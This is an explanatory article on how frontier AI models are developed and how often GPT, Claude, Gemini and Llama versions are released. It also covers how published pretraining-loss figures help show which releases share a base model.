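# Time between frontier AI model generations and how it is spent

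## What happens between one frontier model and the next?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama are the best-known families. Each model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by feeding data through the network, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting them to reduce that error.

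Making a frontier model takes many months from the first preparations, yet leading developers now release new models weeks apart. They can do this because they work on several models at once and because many releases are only partly new.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label anything. The resulting network is the base model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

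A base model has a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this by comparing how two versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, handle the same message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The base version continues the message as if it were the opening of a document, while the post-trained version responds to it as a question from a person.

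Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. One common form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes post-training at a university institute in Abu Dhabi, whose team published its six models together with the training logs. During RL, the largest model worked in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), with a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome.

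The line between pretraining and post-training has blurred. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names several coding models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, whose developers added a step called midtraining, which uses hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of AI agents at work. In the K2 Team's version, midtraining still works by prediction, as pretraining does, but it starts from an existing base model, so it counts as post-training under the broad definition. Some developers list it separately, so anyone comparing durations across companies has to check where each one counts midtraining.

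### The five stages of a development cycle

A development cycle is the calendar time from the first preparation of a model to its release. It has five stages:

1. Building the computing cluster. The developer starts with money, a site, electricity and an order for chips, and ends with many thousands of chips wired together closely enough to train one network. (Some developers rent.) The delay between deciding to get this capacity and being able to use it is the lead time.
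2. Preparing data and running trials. Raw text, code and images go in. Staff filter out junk and duplicates, generate extra synthetic text, and train small models to settle the design. They hand on a finished dataset and a recipe, meaning the size of the network, the mix of data and the settings of the training program.
3. Pretraining. This takes the cluster, the dataset and the recipe, and produces the base model.
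4. Post-training. The base model goes in, along with examples to imitate and tasks to practise on. A candidate for release comes out.
5. Safety testing and approval. Testers probe the candidate for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and managers then release it or send it back for more work.

The small trial runs in the second stage matter a lot because a wrong choice discovered two months into the real run can waste much of the training done by then. Pretraining took most of the K2 Team's compute, so the team made its key decisions beforehand. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step) on models of several sizes, and chose the data mix by predicting how a full-sized model would score on benchmarks.

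Bengio and colleagues divide the process differently. They leave out the cluster, begin with data collection, and continue past release to monitoring and updates. They also point out that the steps often overlap, and that developers typically alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. The five stages are listed here in order of dependence and can overlap in time.

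### Generations, point releases and intervals

A model generation is the set of releases built on one base model, so a new generation starts when a developer pretrains a new base model. A point release is a new public version that comes mainly from further training of the developer's existing base model.

Version numbers may not follow this distinction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, and The Deep Feed's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5* (2026) described it as the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. Miraflow, a software vendor's blog, adds that GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 were all post-training iterations on a single base. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, the step from 5.4 to 5.5 was a change of generation, unlike the similarly numbered step from 5.3 to 5.4.

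The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) similarly treat whatever a developer does to a model after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a series of point releases is one model. The Commission starts the lifecycle when the pretraining run begins and notes that planning and the allocation of computing power come earlier. A development cycle also includes that earlier work.

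When a model's development cycle begins is partly a matter of choice. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment for the model. Such research usually serves more than one model, and counting all of it would stretch every cycle to several years. It makes more sense to count from the first work specific to a model.

The release interval is the calendar time between two successive public releases by one developer. Miraflow puts the interval between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at under seven weeks, but this doesn't establish how long GPT-5.5 took to make. Two models that each take a year to make can be released a month apart if the developer starts the second a month after the first.

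### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Four quantities fix the total:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical top speed that the run achieves. Chips lose most of the rest waiting for data or for one another.

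Take 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. (Nvidia's H100 chip comes close, with a peak of 989 trillion by the Commission's figure.) Let them run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8×10⁶ ≈ 3×10²⁵ FLOP

That is three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model to have "high-impact capabilities". It is also close to the size of a real run from 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 chips for around two months. That is about 960,000 chip-days, compared with 900,000 in the example. Chip-days measure cost, but the relevant measure for the pace of new models is wall-clock time, which was around two months for this run.

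The same equation gives the training time if the other quantities are known. Twice as many chips would finish the example in 45 days if utilisation stayed the same. Utilisation may fall, because more chips on one job have to exchange more data, and Epoch AI calculates that at some scale moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Among the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, as chips became 1.4 times faster and 1.7 times more numerous each year and developers trained for longer. Utilisation contributed little, rising perhaps 1.1-fold a year, and only 22 models had usable estimates of it.

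When a developer describes its model but not its cluster, an outsider can estimate the total compute another way. For a large language model that uses all its weights on every token, compute is roughly 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens. The K2 Team's largest model uses only about 23.6 billion of its weights on any one token, and it was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Counting only the active weights, the formula gives about 2×10²⁴ FLOP, a fifteenth of the total in the worked example. The outsider can then combine this total with a guess at the cluster to estimate training time. The Commission allows developers a 30% margin of error when they estimate their own compute, and outsiders' estimates will often be less accurate.

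### What has to wait, and what does not

Some steps have to happen in order. Pretraining needs a working cluster and a finished recipe, and post-training needs a base model. The K2 Team started each training stage from the previous stage's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights.

The steps within a single training run must also happen in order, because each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the last one. A large cluster can split up the work within a step, but it cannot start the next step until that one is finished. Epoch AI gives a figure of four million tokens per step for two older models, GPT-3 and Falcon-180B. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens would take nearly four million consecutive steps.

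Much other work can happen in parallel. One team can filter text while another installs chips, and testers can write tests before there is a candidate model to run them on. Parts of post-training can run in parallel too. The K2 Team trained five separate RL "experts" from the same checkpoint, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, then merged their weights into one model within minutes. The RL phase therefore lasted only as long as its longest chain of runs, 4.7 days. Supervised fine-tuning couldn't start until the merged model was ready, and it took another 8.6 days.

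The critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the earliest possible finishing date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a cluster takes twelve months, preparing the data takes four, and both start together. Pretraining then takes three months, post-training two and safety testing one. The critical path includes the cluster and takes 18 months. Halving the data work would not change the release date, whereas cutting a month from pretraining would bring it forward by a month. If the cluster already exists, the critical path includes the data work instead and takes ten months, so faster data work would bring the release forward.

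Training times alone understate how long it takes to develop a model. The K2 Team's timeline excludes the gaps between stages, when staff were preparing data, running comparisons or waiting for chips, so adding up the logged runs along the critical path gives only the minimum development time.

### Where the dates come from

Frontier developers publish few internal dates, so many of the durations people cite are inferences. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, one of which was how long the flagship model took to build. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all nine items about compute, including duration. The Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed its duration, as did IBM and Writer, which develop much cheaper models. The index found that the companies whose models probably use the most compute disclosed the least about it.

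Technical reports are the best evidence, especially when published with training logs. But most come from developers who release their models openly, and a run as small as the K2 Team's may be a poor guide to how long a frontier run takes.

Company statements are authoritative on what they cover, but the company chooses what to cover. In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of its base models' pretraining loss, the average error in predicting unseen text. Raschka (2026) welcomed it as "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, plus an internal model. It plots each model by its release or evaluation date, and neither date shows when pretraining started or stopped.

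Press reports vary greatly in reliability. Among the least reliable are stories like *AI竞赛升温* (2026), in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a pseudonymous X post claiming that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Bel, with more than ten trillion weights. Such a claim is no better supported when other outlets repeat it, because it still comes from a single account.

Outside estimates fill some of the gaps, using the compute arithmetic above or clues in the models themselves. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. If the listing is right, OpenAI was still training the model on new material in that month or later. OpenAI could have added that material during or after pretraining, so the cutoff does not show when pretraining ended.

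## How far apart are GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama releases?

The release interval is the easiest part of the schedule to measure, because developers announce their releases but keep most internal dates private. In 2026 the median gap between new main versions was about seven weeks at OpenAI and six at Anthropic. In 2023 and 2024 neither company had a gap shorter than 100 days. Google sped up only in 2026, and Meta went a year without a new flagship.

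Sources sometimes give different release dates for the same model. Epoch AI, whose table of model scores runs from 2023 to August 2026, dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in the model's identifier, but Anthropic announced the model on 4 March. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.3 Codex to 5 February 2026, whereas OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists it on 24 February. The changelog covers the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model, and models sometimes reach the API after their public launch. A 19-day discrepancy is large because a company's releases can be four weeks apart. The GPT and Claude tables below use the public launch date where the dates differ.

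### GPT

| Model | Release date | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | – |
| GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT) | 30 November 2022 | 902 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 104 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 November 2023 | 237 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 189 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 290 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 115 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
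| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 49 |

OpenAI kept releasing models during the 290-day gap before GPT-4.5, but under a different name. Its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, came out in September and December 2024. They were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Whole-number GPT versions have come 1,006, 877 and 392 days apart.

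Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT users and API developers were to follow within days. However, OpenAI's log lists the API release on 3 September, the launch day. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety testing.

The average interval between OpenAI releases depends on which models are counted. The two models in Astra, OpenAI's largest size, came out 75 days apart, based on the GPT-6.2 Astra release date in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Between them, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Counting those dates as well gives an average interval of 19 days. Adding two specialised models, GPT-6 Rosalind for biology and GPT-6 Cyber for security work,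 brings the average below two weeks.

### Claude

Anthropic also sells models in several sizes. Haiku is the smallest, followed by Sonnet and Opus, and in June 2026 the company added Fable above them. The table leaves out the Haiku models and any Sonnet that was weaker than the Opus then on sale.

| Model | Release date | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 14 March 2023 | – |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 | 119 |
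| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | 133 |
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | 104 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 124 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 125 |
| Claude 4 (Opus and Sonnet) | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 56 |
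| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 |

From 2023 until early 2025, Anthropic released models at regular intervals of about four months. The gaps since then have been shorter, partly because it runs two lines side by side. For example, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out 60 days apart, with Fable 5.1 between them.

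A launch date may not mark the start of continuous access. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, so customers had the model for three days and then waited 19. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards so that anyone can use it. A tracker that counts names would also log their launch as two releases.

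### Gemini

| Model | Release date | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 13 December 2023 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 153 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024 | 211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 110 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 63 |
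| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (selected users) | 28 October 2026 | under 76 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 21 |

The dates up to Gemini 3.7 come from Epoch AI. The choice of date matters more for Google than for the other companies, because Google often previews a model long before most people can use it. For example, it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and counting from then would shorten the first gap in the table from five months to about two.

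The Gemini 4 dates come from Artificial Analysis, which described Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Another of those four, Gemini 4 Argon, came out before Carbon, so the true gap before Carbon is shorter than 76 days. Whole-number Gemini versions have come out about once a year since 2023. Google has sped up only the releases between them, and in 2026 most of those were Flash models, which are smaller and cheaper.

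### How the Llama line ended

| Model | Release date | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | – |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 144 |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 275 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 96 |
| Llama 3.2 | 24 September 2024 | 63 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 December 2024 | 73 |
| Llama 4 (Scout and Maverick) | 5 April 2025 | 120 |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 368 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 92 |
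| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 27 |

For most of 2024, Meta released models about as often as its rivals. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 as a family of three models but released only the two smaller ones, because the largest, Behemoth, was still in training. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth to the autumn or later, as engineers struggled to improve it enough. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. Epoch AI's table doesn't include Behemoth or any Llama model after version 4. Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, came 368 days after Llama 4. During that gap, OpenAI released six of the versions in the GPT table, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, and Anthropic released five of those in the Claude table, from Claude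 4 to Opus 4.6.

Meta gained on the leading models during the 368 days between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, the longest gap in any of the four tables since 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.0, 11.6 points behind the best model at the time, and Muse Spark scored 152.6, 6.0 points behind. After the rename, the intervals between Meta's releases fell to 92 and then 27 days.

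### The published counts

The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported in September that a new model came out every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Its article *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) attributes these figures to an animated chart on X. The chart covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, with 42 major models since the launch of ChatGPT.

The chart probably counts main versions, as the tables above do. One model every 73 days is five a year, and the tables list five releases by the two companies in 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 1, 2 and 2.1. Because the chart pools both companies, each company's own interval is roughly twice as long. 新智元 separately counted flagships up to 22 September 2026 and found eight from Anthropic and six from OpenAI in 265 days, or one every 33 days for Anthropic, one every 44 for OpenAI and one every 19 for the pair.

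Adding at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese developers lowers the average interval to about six days, the figure in the article's headline. A pooled interval shrinks with each added company, even if no company releases models faster. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted the chart with a forecast of one model a day by early 2027. To reach that rate by themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to release models eighteen times as often within months.

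The same article says Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second, without giving a rule for which releases count. Counting only Opus and Fable launches gives similar gaps, with four launches in the 181 days to the end of June (one every 45 days) and three in the 84 days from 1 July to 22 September (one every 28). 新智元 must use a slightly different rule, because it counts eight models and there are only seven here.

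The size of the acceleration depends on which dates and models are counted. The second period ends on a launch day, which shortens the average gap. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and extending the count to the end of that month raises the second-half average to 38 days. With smaller models included, Anthropic launched six models in the first half of the year, or one every 30 days. A later edition of Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) adds Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, making six from July to November, or one every 26 days. The average gap between models of all sizes therefore shrank by about 15%, far less than the near-halving that 新智元 reported.

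In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz used Artificial Analysis' catalogue to count model releases from major developers. He found about 20 a month, with no acceleration from November 2025 to August 2026. This doesn't contradict the chart on X, which compares 2026 with 2023, because most of the speed-up may have happened before November 2025.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) also finds that releases are becoming more frequent. Across ten developers, it reports one release every 17.4 days in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. Its total for the first seven months of 2026 works out at one every 3.9 days. The report is weak evidence because software compiled it from other people's trackers. It also finds only about eight models a month, while Tunguz finds 20, so the count depends heavily on which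 models a catalogue includes.

Tunguz also took a more useful measurement, the time between new models that raised the top score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index by at least three points. The median was about 3.5 months, but the sample covers only nine and a half months, so the median can rest on only a handful of gaps.

Other counts try to include only important releases. In *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), SwiftAlerts aimed to exclude point releases and minor checkpoints. It counted 13 releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI, eight by Google and seven by Meta from early 2023 to June 2026, and concluded that Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled and OpenAI's had more than doubled. But Meta's total must include the point releases Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, since there were only four whole-number Llamas. SwiftAlerts also counted no Meta releases in the year to June 2026,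 although Muse Spark came out in April. Another tally, Headless Mode's *Claude Opus 4.6*, had already counted 12 major Anthropic releases by February, before Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 came out.

### One family, five answers

The Claude releases show how much the rule matters. Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025 and Fable 5, the first model of the Claude 5 series, 383 days later. The table below applies five rules to the releases after Claude 4 through Fable 5, using Epoch AI's scores.

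| What counts as a release | Number | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every new Claude model | 9 | 43 days |
| Models that raised Claude's own best ECI score | 7 | 55 days |
| Models at least 3 ECI points above the last one counted, starting from Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 96 days |
| Whole-number versions | 1 | 383 days |
| Models that beat every developer's best ECI score | 1 | 719 days |

The last interval starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the previous Claude model to hold the overall record. OpenAI or Google held the record for the next two years. Anthropic's models kept improving (its best score rose by more than 27 points before Fable 5), but each new Claude arrived when another company was ahead. The overall record is therefore a poor way to judge one company, though it is much better for judging the field.

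### Which measure tracks progress?

Across all developers, Epoch AI's scores contain 11 new records between o1 in December 2024 and Fable 5 in June 2026, on average 49 days apart. Some margins were so small that they could easily be noise. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29 points, but the 90% confidence interval on GPT-5 Pro's score is more than three points wide.

Most of these drop out if each model has to beat the last one counted by at least three points. Starting from o1, five remain: o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. They are 98 days apart on average, or a little over three months. Tunguz's 3.5 months comes from a different index, where three points may not represent the same improvement, but both figures are far longer than the gaps between releases.

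The time between improvements of a fixed size is the best of these intervals for tracking progress. Splitting an improvement into smaller releases barely changes it, because the interval ends only when the total gain reaches the fixed size. The release interval is easier to distort, since a developer can cut it by two thirds by splitting one improvement into three releases, and users still end up with the same model. Whole-number versions have the opposite problem. They can miss large improvements because a company chooses when to use the next number, and it may release a large improvement, or even a new base model, as a decimal version.

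The step size is still arbitrary, and a five-point rule would give longer gaps than a three-point one. The underlying quantity is the slope, or how many points the frontier gains per year. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the record-setting models and found gains of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models, which began with o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. At those rates, a ten-point gain takes about 20 months for non-reasoning models and under nine months for reasoning models. If progress is linear, a developer that keeps pace with the frontier and halves the time between its releases also halves its average gain per release.

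The newer line ends at Fable 5. No model in Epoch AI's table beat that score in the next two months, though Claude Opus 5 came within a point. The table ends before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and release dates alone don't show whether the autumn's releases stayed on the line.

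## Does a new version number mean a newly pretrained model?

Usually it does not. OpenAI released 15 main versions from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and they seem to be built on about six base models. Anthropic's version names have matched its base models more closely, at least since autumn 2026. Google has published too little for anyone to tell.

Companies rarely announce which releases share a base model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, but doesn't say whether OpenAI pretrained a new base model. Before that launch, forecasters used knowledge cutoffs and prices to guess at a family tree in AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*. Models with different cutoffs probably have different base models, and models with similar prices are probably similar in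 size.

OpenAI and then Anthropic provided much better evidence in late 2026 by publishing the pretraining loss of their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two products built on the same base model should therefore have the same loss, even if the company trained them differently afterwards.

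### What OpenAI measured

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same text from its own codebase. It kept this text out of the training data so that a model could not do well by memorising it.

The score is log-perplexity. Raschka explains that it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text.

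log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the correct token)

A model that assigned every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37% (e^−0.99, a geometric mean), and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | about 0.99 |
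| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | close to GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 |

The two oldest values are OpenAI's own round figures, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The three-digit values come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The comparisons for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

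### Matching names to base models

Models with clearly different losses have different base models, but models with similar losses can too. The losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ by less than 0.01, yet OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) between them, and a new tokenizer nearly always means a new pretraining run. The number of distinct losses is therefore a minimum count of base models.

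The record supports some of the old guesses. AI Futures Project thought o1 was GPT-4o with reasoning training added, and the two have the same loss. It also thought OpenAI used the name o3 for two models, one announced in December 2024 and built on GPT-4o, and another released in April 2025 and built on the cheaper GPT-4.1. The released o3's loss is 0.002 lower than GPT-4o's. That fits a change of base model, but it could also mean that OpenAI pretrained GPT-4o a little further on newer text.

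GPT-5 probably had a weaker base model than GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2 sits near GPT-4 on OpenAI's chart, well above GPT-4.5, which suggests a weaker base, and the same should be true of GPT-5 unless OpenAI changed bases between the two releases. The group's best guess, that GPT-5 was GPT-4.5 or a new base of similar size plus reasoning training, therefore looks wrong. Cost is a likely reason for using a weaker base. OpenAI charged customers about 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's output as for GPT-4o's, and AI Futures Project estimated from this that GPT-4.5 was five times as big.

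GPT-5.5 brought a clear improvement in the base model and GPT-5 did not, even though GPT-5 was the one with a new whole number. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

It is unclear how GPT-5.3's base relates to GPT-5.2's. According to Miraflow, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 all share a base, but Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. If the loss fell at that point, GPT-5.3 can't have had exactly the same base as GPT-5.2. OpenAI may have pretrained the old base further, which would also be consistent with The Deep Feed's report that GPT-5.5 was the first *fully* retrained base since GPT-4.5.

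### The break in early 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly four to ten times.

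The slower line, 0.022 a year, describes the period before 2026 poorly because it averages a sharp drop with a long plateau. The loss fell by about 0.08 in the 104 days between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 0.008 in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3. The "seven times" figure would be much larger if the record began with GPT-4.

Most of the recent fall also came later than the February break suggests. GPT-5.5 was still near GPT-4.5's 0.876 in April, and the remaining drop of about 0.115, to GPT-6.2 Astra, took under seven months. The unreleased model is another 0.029 lower, equal to about ten weeks of progress at METR's faster rate or 16 months at the slower one.

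This is surprising because, under the standard scaling laws, each further reduction in loss of a given size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. A developer that expands its training runs at a steady rate should therefore see the loss fall more and more slowly. For the decline to speed up, OpenAI must have enlarged its runs abruptly, improved its data or methods abruptly (perhaps with help from AI), or changed something that affects the measurement. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data or methods.

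METR's other puzzle is that it found no comparable acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability, according to 机器之心. A given fall in loss therefore doesn't produce a fixed gain in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could be why the loss data break from their trend while the ECI and another index, MCI, do not.

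A base model's loss measures how well it predicts text without reasoning first, whereas the capability indices score the finished product, often after it has written out a long chain of reasoning. If OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models improved mainly by using this reasoning better, and its 2026 models improved mainly in their base models, the capability score could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

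### Could the chart be misleading?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out text.

A small test set makes each score less precise. But every model read the same text, so an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the scores in the same direction. The imprecision could easily account for the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, though it is much less likely to produce a fall of more than 0.1.

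The tokenizer is a more serious problem for the older part of the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and OpenAI moved to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces, each piece is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises. If o200k produced 5% fewer tokens, for example, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.904 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and much of the plateau after GPT-4 would actually be steady progress. An uncorrected switch in 2024 would exaggerate the acceleration, but it couldn't create a steep fall two years later.

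The choice of pretraining text could improve a model's predictions of OpenAI's code. Pretraining data changes from one base model to the next, and a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, will predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily being better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one thing labs adjust.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text. Better data cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better model recipes. Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so the exact ratio may not hold at the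 frontier. But if data matters anywhere near as much there, a fixed sample of one company's code is a risky basis for measuring general progress.

These doubts matter less for counting base models. Even if OpenAI's models improved more on code than on other text, GPT-6.2 Astra clearly has a different base model from GPT-5.2.

### Two years of failed runs?

A simpler explanation for the break is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) presents this as the null hypothesis in *gw's Shortform* and faults METR for omitting it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appears to be the model released as GPT-5.5 in April. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research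 at once, and then used computing capacity it had already built for a few larger runs, which may have overlapped.

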